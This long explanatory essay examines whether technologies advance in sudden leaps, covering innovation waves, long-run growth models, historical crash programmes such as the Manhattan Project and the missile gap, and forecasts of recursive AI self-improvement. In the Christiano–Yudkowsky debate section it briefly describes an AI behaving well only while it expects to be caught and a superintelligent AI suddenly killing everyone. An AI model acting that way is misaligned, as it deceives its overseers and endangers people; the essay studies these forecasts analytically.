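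In each case the first technical step into the new use was small. The large changes came afterwards, because the new customers wanted different things and could pay for them. The equipment improved steadily, but newspaper and gramophone companies suddenly faced a new competitor. Levinthal's account fits radio well but fits nuclear weapons poorly, because their jump came from a new source of energy.

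### Do innovations come in waves?

Gerhard Mensch, a German economist, argued in *Stalemate in Technology* (1975) that inventions arrive fairly steadily, but that basic innovations, which first bring inventions to market and start new industries, cluster in depressions. In his account, firms make money in good times by improving what they already sell. When those markets are full and profits fall, firms have less to lose by trying something new. Mensch found peaks in basic innovations around 1825, 1886 and 1935.

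If he was right, poor returns across an economy would be a reason to expect a leap soon. But his critics, especially Christopher Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete, objected that the clusters depended on which innovations he had listed and how he had dated them. It is often unclear whether to date a product from its first sale or its first successful version, and a few years' difference can move it from a boom to a slump. The critics also found that many of the innovations of the 1930s came late in the decade, when economies were recovering and governments were rearming.

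Chance alone also produces clusters. If basic innovations arrived at random, averaging one a year, about 37 years in a century would have none and 8 would have three or more. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested several lists of innovations in 2003 and found slightly more clustering than chance would produce, but no regular wave. Counts of innovations therefore give little support to Perez's cycles, which build on Schumpeter's.

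### Growth over thousands of years

Over a long enough period, even the Industrial Revolution looks sudden. Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology fed more people without making them richer for long, and the larger population then had still more ideas. In the simplest version of his model, the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size:

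growth rate = a × population

where a is a constant. Each time the population doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the following ones take 500, 250 and 125, and the total never exceeds 2,000 years. The model therefore predicts an infinite population on a definite date, although nothing in it ever jumps.

Kremer found that population growth rose with population for most of the last million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off at the end of the last ice age. In 1500 the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His model predicts this order, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

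The pattern broke down in the 1960s, when world population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year. It is now below 1 per cent. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve and announced, half as a joke, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion. Kremer explains the change by saying that people with higher incomes eventually have fewer children, so better technology no longer produces more inventors. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research at a rising pace, think AI would restore the link between technology and the number of inventors, because a richer economy could build more artificial researchers.

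Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the same history as a series of steps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided it into periods of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. World output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. He estimated that it would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and, by his estimate, would become about 140 times faster again with industry.

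Another step of that size would make output double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought this might happen within a century, because each earlier period had ended after output had grown a few hundredfold. He called this weak evidence, and it rests on only two changes. The estimate of nine to sixteen days also relies on a doubtful doubling time for the industrial period. World output has recently taken about twenty years to double, and the same step from that rate would give a doubling time of one to two months.

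The early data are the weakest part of both models. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC run from about 1 million to 10 million. If the population then rose to about 200 million by the year 1, it doubled about every 1,300 years on average using the lowest estimate, or every 2,300 using the highest. Incomes are even less certain. Hanson used figures from the economist Brad DeLong, who had no direct records of early incomes and estimated them partly from population growth, so the figures can't be used as an independent test of how income and population are related.

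Historians disagree about how incomes changed even in England, which has unusually good records. Crafts and Mills note that Gregory Clark, who worked from wages and other incomes, found people no richer at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier, while estimates based on output show a clear rise. Errors in the historical estimates are too small to change the conclusion that the world economy grows far faster now than it did under farming. But they are large enough that a smooth curve fits the data about as well as a few separate steps, and a forecast of another step depends on which description is right.

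## What happened when people hurried toward an expected leap?

Governments have sometimes spent heavily to be the first to make a technological leap, before they could be sure it would happen or that a rival was attempting it. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and after 1957 it expanded its missile forces because it thought the Soviet Union was gaining a lead. In the 1980s Japan and the United States both tried to build thinking machines, and from 1987 they competed to find uses for a new kind of superconductor.

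| | Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Missile gap, 1957–61 | Thinking machines, 1982–93 | Superconductors, from 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected leap | A vastly more powerful bomb | Hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles | Computers that see, reason and converse | Power lines and magnets with cheap cooling |
| Knowledge of rivals | Very little until late 1943 | Mostly guesswork until 1961 | Published plans | Published research |
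| Spending | $2.2 billion | About a dozen weapons programmes at once | About $400 million in Japan, $1 billion in the US | Over $100 million a year in the US by 1990 |
| What arrived | A working bomb in three years | Many American missiles, very few Soviet ones | Research prototypes | Specialised products, over decades |
| Effect of haste | The bomb came years earlier | A larger American force, sooner | Useful research but no leap | Faster research but little early use |

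### The race for the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In 1938 scientists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, which could drive such a reaction. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, urging an American effort. Like many other refugees from Europe, Szilard feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

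In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before any American bomb could be ready. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones. The German physicists did know about the main possibilities, but that same month, as Belfield recounts in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Germany decided against a bomb. Its leaders expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Their estimate was about right, since the Americans took three years with far more to spend.

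The American programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, went far over budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives a first estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final cost of $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much. Some of the money went toward saving time. Engineers didn't know which nuclear fuel they could produce soon enough, so they built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington State at the same time. Trying one after the other could have delayed them by years if the first had failed.

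Evidence that Germany wasn't racing built up slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. British agents could easily follow its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any doubt remained. By June the secretary of war was describing the race to congressmen in the past tense. In November, eight months before the first test of an American bomb, Samuel Goudsmit found documents in Strasbourg that convinced him. Goudsmit was the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes his later view that the evidence was "irrefutable", though at the time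 he wanted further checks.

Suppose a crash programme costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 200 if the enemy is building a bomb. The programme is worth paying for if the chance that the enemy is building one is above 5 per cent. In 1942 a careful scientist could easily have put the chance higher than that. By the end of 1944 it was surely much lower, but the Americans had already spent most of the money. If finishing cost only another 2, even a 1 per cent chance would justify it. Groves set no threshold, and under his standard of proof the project would have continued until Germany surrendered.

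The project had also acquired other purposes. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory during the war for moral reasons, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, an official history. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others who shared his doubts stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide. Security officers ordered him not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he couldn't try to persuade anyone to follow him.

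Szilard stayed, but tried to limit how the government used the bomb. On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, explained that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan refused to surrender after he had published the terms he would impose. They said the American lead carried an "obligation of restraint", because other countries would eventually have such bombs too. They didn't ask him to stop developing the weapon. Belfield writes that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

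Haste brought the bomb forward. Belfield suggests that it might otherwise have come a decade later, since a government would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. He hopes that a bomb invented after Stalin's death in 1953 would have been easier to control. That is possible, but Stalin might have built one first. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, which it had built with the help of American secrets. The historian Vincent Houghton notes that American experts had thought a Soviet bomb unlikely before 1953, so governments can underestimate their rivals as well as overestimate them.

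### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A committee appointed by President Eisenhower soon warned that the United States was falling behind. If the Soviet Union had several hundred ICBMs, it could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960. In late 1957 the CIA had expected it to have 100 by 1960 and the Air Force had expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

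In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes where the number 500 came from. In the mid-1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers by 1961. The Soviet air force had encouraged such fears at a 1955 air show by repeatedly flying the same few bombers past foreign observers. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories couldn't be producing nearly that many. Most analysts still believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first, so they decided it must be building 500 missiles instead.

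By August 1960 the agencies had little more information. In a secret estimate, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing missiles. They hadn't positively identified any working launch site outside the known test range, and they relied partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that finding so little was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to exaggerated forecasts.

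The table shows how many ICBM launchers each service expected. The 1960 forecasts for 1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo.

| | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The joint estimate was so much lower because satellites had begun photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. In the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The Air Force dissented and still claimed that there were about 50. Kaplan puts the true number at four. The Soviet Union did threaten America's allies,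 with an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The historian Tim Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library, said that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew his country was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage. Naftali also defended the American presidents, saying that the Soviet Union was pressing them over Berlin and that without good intelligence they couldn't safely assume it was bluffing.

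Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on the problem at RAND. Belfield quotes him recalling that he worked seventy-hour weeks and refused to join the pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. He remembered a 1961 estimate of four Soviet missiles, below the range in the September document. He cared less about the number than about what it implied. If Soviet leaders could have built hundreds of missiles and had chosen not to, they probably weren't planning to conquer the world. He came to think that he and his colleagues had made war more likely by working so hard on a threat that didn't exist.

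By then the United States had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack, according to Bird and Bird's CIA study, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Ellsberg put the number of working American ICBMs in 1961 at about forty, ten times the Soviet total. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought twenty to forty would be enough. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, eventually settled on a thousand of the new Minuteman missiles. He knew by then that the missile gap had never existed and privately called it a myth, but the armed forces and Congress still wanted a large force.

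Belfield estimates that the scare brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years. That seems too long for development, because the United States had tried to fly an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success. The scare probably had more effect on how many the Americans built. Hurrying the reconnaissance programmes was more worthwhile. According to Gene Poteat, a retired CIA officer, the agency had the U-2 spy plane flying within about nine months of Eisenhower's order. Satellites then gave Kennedy the evidence that the earlier forecasts had lacked.

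### The thinking machines of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build what it called fifth-generation computers. It hoped they would understand speech, translate languages and answer questions like a human expert. The researchers planned to build these abilities on logical inference. For example, given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and a rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, a computer can infer that Anna is Clara's grandmother. Existing machines made at most about 100,000 such inferences a second. The researchers wanted between 100 million and a billion, using many processors at once.

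Japan presented plans for its computing programme to foreign experts at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck publicised it in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Britain responded with its own £350 million programme, and American companies formed a research consortium. The military research agency DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Its managers had military reasons for wanting thinking machines, but the Japanese programme helped them persuade Congress.

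The size of the Japanese programme should have calmed the alarm. It cost about $40 million a year for ten years, while IBM alone was spending billions of dollars a year on research and development. Governments could have learned this from published budgets. It was harder to judge whether the approach would work, because nobody had shown that a machine would understand language if it made inferences fast enough. People paid less attention to that question because they were afraid of losing a race.

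DARPA spent about $1 billion more on computing research over the next ten years than it otherwise would have. It promised three demonstrations: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. In 1985 the vehicle followed a kilometre of road at about 3 kilometres an hour. It later went faster, but it was no use to the army, and DARPA dropped the project when it cut AI funding at the end of the decade.

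By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built prototypes with hundreds of processors. The prototypes made inferences very quickly but couldn't hold a conversation. Ordinary chips had improved so much that companies saw little reason to buy specialized machines, and the ministry gave the software away.

Both programmes trained many researchers, and the American one helped to develop parallel computers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued the work on driverless vehicles, and in 1995 one of their cars steered itself for most of a journey across the United States. But companies didn't offer the public rides without a safety driver until about 2020, and they relied on methods very different from hand-written rules. The leap that both governments expected within ten years took about thirty-five, and their spending in the 1980s probably sped it up only slightly.

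### The superconductor rush of 1987

The superconductor rush began early in 1987, when physicists in Houston and Alabama found a ceramic that superconducted at 93 kelvins. Earlier superconductors needed expensive liquid helium, but engineers could cool this one with liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvins and costs far less. Newspapers forecast floating trains, much faster computers and power lines that wasted no electricity.

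In July 1987 President Reagan presented an eleven-point plan at a conference on commercial uses of superconductors, from which the organisers excluded foreign delegates. The plan would strengthen American companies' patents, limit public access to valuable results from government laboratories and make it easier for the companies to do research together. The Defense Department was to spend about $150 million over three years. Many Americans feared that their scientists would make the discoveries and Japanese companies would make the money, as they thought had happened with consumer electronics. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that many American companies were waiting to see what happened while their Japanese competitors invested.

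Those companies turned out to lose little by waiting. The new materials are brittle, so engineers couldn't simply draw them into wire like copper. A solid piece also consists of many small crystals, and current passes poorly between crystals unless they line up within a few degrees. Strong magnetic fields cause further losses. Engineers eventually learned to deposit a thin, well-aligned layer on flexible metal tape, but they needed many years to make it in useful lengths.

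The first products appeared in the 1990s and were specialised, such as filters for mobile-phone masts. In 2008, twenty-one years after the discovery, a utility on Long Island connected a 600-metre superconducting cable to its transmission grid. In 2021 engineers in Massachusetts used superconducting tape to build a very powerful magnet for a planned fusion reactor. Most hospital scanners still use the older metal superconductors. Japanese companies became important producers of the tape, but for decades there was no large market for either country to capture.

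### Rivals, leaps and customers

The four cases show that the claim that a leap is coming and the claim that a rival is racing toward it each need their own evidence. Nuclear weapons were a real leap, but Germany had given up on them before the Americans built their main factories. ICBMs were also a real leap, and the Soviet Union flew the first one but built very few. Japan did have a programme to build thinking machines, but such machines were decades away. In superconductivity, both the leap and the Japanese competition were real, but hurrying produced little that anyone could sell.

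A leap in the laboratory may also take a long time to become useful. The atomic bomb needed only one customer, who cared little about the price, and two bombs were enough to affect the war. A superconducting cable has to compete with copper, which is cheap and reliable. The Congressional Research Service draws a similar contrast between the Manhattan Project and American energy research after the oil crisis of 1973. Energy researchers had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and they had to produce something private customers wanted. The government set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that companies considered too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

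The bomb, missile and computer programmes all outlasted the beliefs that started them. American scientists kept working on the bomb after the German threat had gone, and the United States kept adding missiles after the gap had disappeared. Japan's computer programme ran for its full ten years, although industry had lost interest in its machines. The superconductor research also continued, but the belief behind it was at least partly right, and patient work eventually produced useful wire.

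### The case for haste

Some leaps came sooner because people hurried. Without the Manhattan Project, nobody would have had an atomic bomb in 1945. The Apollo programme, which cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, landed people on the Moon in 1969, eight years after Congress decided to fund it. In 2020 companies developed vaccines against Covid-19 in less than a year, partly because governments paid them to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the trials would succeed. Many more people would have died if the vaccines had arrived even a few months later.

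These efforts built on a good deal of existing science. Grace points out that by the time people understood nuclear weapons were possible, it was already well worth trying to build them on a huge scale. Vaccine researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. More money could then speed up the work, because engineers could try several methods at once and build factories before the tests were finished. In the 1980s, more money couldn't speed up work on thinking machines in the same way, because nobody knew which method would work.

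People can also be right to hurry even if they are wrong about their rivals. One reader of Belfield's essay argued that the atomic scientists made the right choice given what they knew, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. Belfield agreed that they were arguably right to begin, but his criticism is much stronger for the period after 1943, when they could have learned more about Germany and changed course.

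Four famous cases can't show how often haste succeeds. Another reader made this objection to Belfield, who replied that he had meant to give a warning, not to measure how common such mistakes are. The Congressional Research Service's comparison covers only three efforts and gives no success rate either. Linda Cohen and Roger Noll came closer to measuring one in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), a study of six American programmes to develop commercial technology, including a supersonic airliner, a breeder reactor and synthetic fuels. They judged only the communications satellite programme a clear success, though they thought the solar cell programme had been making good progress before the government cut its budget. Six is still a small sample, and most of those programmes weren't races towards a sudden leap.

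To estimate properly how much hurrying helps, researchers would need a list of crash programmes compiled without regard to how they ended, and a definition of success fixed in advance. They would also need to compare those programmes with similar technologies that nobody hurried, because governments tend to choose projects that already look promising, and some of those would have succeeded soon anyway.

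## Is AI advancing in leaps or steadily?

In the 1980s, governments paid for projects to build thinking machines, but nobody knew how to build them. AI companies now sell systems that converse, write software, and already help design their successors. People still disagree about whether AI will keep improving in steps they can follow, or whether a single step will take it from useful to overwhelming before anyone can respond.

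### The AI before the last one

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on making language models do what people want, expects AI to advance steadily. In a 2018 essay he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. Companies will be trying hard to profit from this weaker AI, so it should change the world almost as fast as its successor would. He therefore forecast that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so the warning would be hard to miss.

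In a written debate with Christiano in 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come before a powerful one, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which combined mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in computer Go. He also argued that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the technology.

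Yudkowsky also thought institutional delays would hide AI's early effects. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if testing and approval take the rest of the year. An AI that would probably get caught acting against its makers has reason to behave well, while a slightly more capable one that is sure of success does not. He therefore expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone.

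Christiano explained the gap between chimpanzees and humans by saying that evolution selected animals for survival, not for building spacecraft, so that ability could shoot up as a side effect. Engineers, he argued, will be trying to make AI useful, and whatever people work hard to improve tends to improve gradually. Past technologies give him some support, since their features jumped more often than their overall performance. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano had shown only that AI might differ from evolution. In his view, evolution found a small design change that brought a huge gain in general ability, and engineers could stumble on one too.

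Some readers thought the example of cars and horses settled the debate in Yudkowsky's favour, because an investor who studied only the steady improvement of horses would have missed the car. Christiano said that new methods overtake old ones, but that they usually start out worse and improve in public view. He guessed that about a tenth of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps. AI Impacts found a similar figure, 14 per cent, in a sample that researchers had picked for its jumps. Christiano's critics answered that a few jumps can matter more than all the ordinary progress.

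Paul Christiano, who expects steady progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden leaps, struggled to find a near-term forecast on which they disagreed. The best they found was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. If this were the only evidence, someone previously undecided should now favour Yudkowsky's view by about two to one. But both men had thought the result unlikely, and an AI can get good at mathematics surprisingly early without leaping to superintelligence.

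### Reasons to expect AI to be an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that AI will advance in a sudden leap even though most technologies don't. It finds none of them convincing but treats the question as open.

One argument for a sudden leap is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it would gain almost all of the capability at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things and jumps have still been rare. Another argument is that a company could run a huge number of copies of an AGI as soon as it had trained one. But those copies would replace copies of a slightly worse AI, much as a new music player replaces an old one on millions of computers. Copying can magnify a jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

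The argument from uneven skills has held up better. To replace a worker completely, an AI must be good enough at the part of the job it does worst, and by then it may be far better than any person at the rest. By the time a driverless car is safe enough for every road, for example, it may be superb at noticing bicycles, so cyclists could become much safer in a short time. AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another, and that people can use a new technology alongside the old one long before it replaces it. Both points are fair, but current models are very strong at mathematics and unreliable at some ordinary office work, which is the uneven pattern the argument depends on.

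AI Impacts was also unconvinced by the idea of an intelligence explosion. It pointed out that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate. It said it would reconsider if measurements of how the parts of the loop affect each other implied very fast growth. Economists have now begun to make such measurements.

### When AI does the research

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes his reasoning that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. But an explosion would not follow if each improvement were much harder to find than the last.

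The balance between the two effects depends on a single number, usually written r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into AI software doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research effort supplied each year.

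If r is 2, the first doubling of total effort makes the software four times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much effort, but the researchers now work four times as fast, so they finish in half the time. If r is 0.5, the first doubling makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient. The next doubling still takes twice as much effort, but the researchers work only 1.4 times as fast, so they need 1.4 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

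| | r = 0.5 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for each of the first four doublings of effort | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 12, 10.5, 9, 8 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| Total months | 87 | 39 | 22.5 |
| Gain in software efficiency | 4-fold | 28-fold | 256-fold |

When r is 2, the waiting times add up to less than two years no matter how many doublings follow, so in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient within two years. Real software must reach some limit before then. When r is 1.2, progress also speeds up, but slowly enough that people might mistake it for an ordinary productive period.

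In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both a fizzle and an explosion faster than the one in the last column of the table. They guessed that automating AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. In a 2023 model that also counted growing budgets and better chips, Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

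### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The calculation above assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, a better model raises research effort by less than its own improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add this missing step. They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no extra chips and no extra staff, and the condition is

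r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI from better software) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. The estimate of the last term uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across past models, each additional point on the index has corresponded to roughly 15 per cent more effective compute. The calculation assumes that r is 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive, because a 15 per cent gain in research productivity eventually makes software 15 per cent more efficient, which adds another point.

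The measured gain seems to be smaller than the threshold requires. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive, a compounded gain of 9 per cent a point. Meeting the threshold would have required them to be roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a research group that tests advanced AI, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2 to 4 per cent a point.

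This is reassuring, but only moderately, because r is so uncertain. The paper lists several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows each year. If research effort triples every year in each case, they imply these thresholds:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
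| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI and covers every stage of making a model. Combined with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, it would already put the loop above the threshold. But both figures are at the high end, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

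An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19 per cent a point, well over the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

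### Chips, experiments and other obstacles

An AI that comes up with many ideas still has to test them, and tests use chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. Millions of AIs doing research could make quick progress with the chips they have if thinking can replace experiments, but they will mostly wait for chips if every new idea needs more experiments.

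In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can substitute between staff and computing, based on how the companies had divided their spending as prices changed. Their main estimate suggested that companies could substitute one for the other quite easily. When they assumed instead that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they found almost no room for substitution. The best available data therefore fit both an intelligence explosion and a stall, depending on whether experiments do have to grow this way, which nobody has tested. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test it by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing, though that would be expensive.

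AI may also be good at improving only some parts of its own design. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from $100 to $55. If AI makes it a hundred times cheaper, the total is still $50.50. Progress looks explosive for a while, but efficiency can't quite double unless AI learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think spurts are likely. They expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing software run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model.

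A further obstacle is that many past software improvements helped only in very large models. If companies stopped adding chips, software improvements might soon stop helping. But researchers may have concentrated on ideas that suit large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for other ideas, so the historical record could make this obstacle look worse than it is.

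Expert forecasts differ widely. In a METR survey published in August 2025, forecasters with strong records gave a median 8 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and AI experts gave 20 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. These forecasts can both be right, because an AI could design its successor and still have to wait for chips.

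### The emergent abilities of 2022

Researchers were already arguing about sudden jumps in language models before AI could do much research. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent abilities". On tasks such as three-digit arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models' results. If such jumps were common, the next model might suddenly be able to do something dangerous.

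The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, at Stanford, argued that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and the model gets a mark only if every digit is right. As a model becomes steadily more accurate on each digit, its score does this:

| Accuracy on each digit | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.6% | 11% | 60% |

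"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 90% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses. With partial credit, or enough test questions to measure very low scores, most of the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

Later work supports part of the original claim. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even under more lenient scoring. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that researchers could sometimes predict such a rise by giving smaller models extra training on the task. Schaeffer and his co-authors were right about the models, but users often need a complete answer and may still experience a leap. A program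 with one wrong line may not run at all, so a model whose line-by-line accuracy improves smoothly can become useful rather suddenly.

### What the tests show in 2026

The same scoring problem affects the most dramatic result of 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September on the foundation's standard setup. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a second setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, so the software around a model can raise its score as much as months of progress.

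The rise looks more regular when the scores are expressed as odds, the ratio of success to failure. A score of 0.5 per cent is odds of about 1 to 200, 30 per cent is about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7 per cent is about 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled each month from late March to late July, then rose slightly more slowly, about fourfold in the six weeks to early September. This growth is extremely fast but not a sudden jump. Three scores from different companies' models can't establish a trend, and a game score isn't exactly a success rate, so this shows only that the scores can be explained without a leap.

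Epoch's index, by contrast, has risen about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. Before then it rose a little over half as fast, so its growth sped up, but without a large jump. The current pace is about what growing inputs would produce on their own. At the earlier estimate of 13.5-fold growth a year in effective compute, the relationship Cunningham and colleagues used would give roughly 17 points a year. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the index should have been rising faster than that, and up to September it wasn't.

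But an average can hide sudden jumps on individual tests. If models went from complete failure to complete success overnight on a different one of forty tests each month, the average would climb by 2.5 points a month in an almost straight line. Epoch's method is more sophisticated than a plain average, but it also combines many tests that models master at different times.

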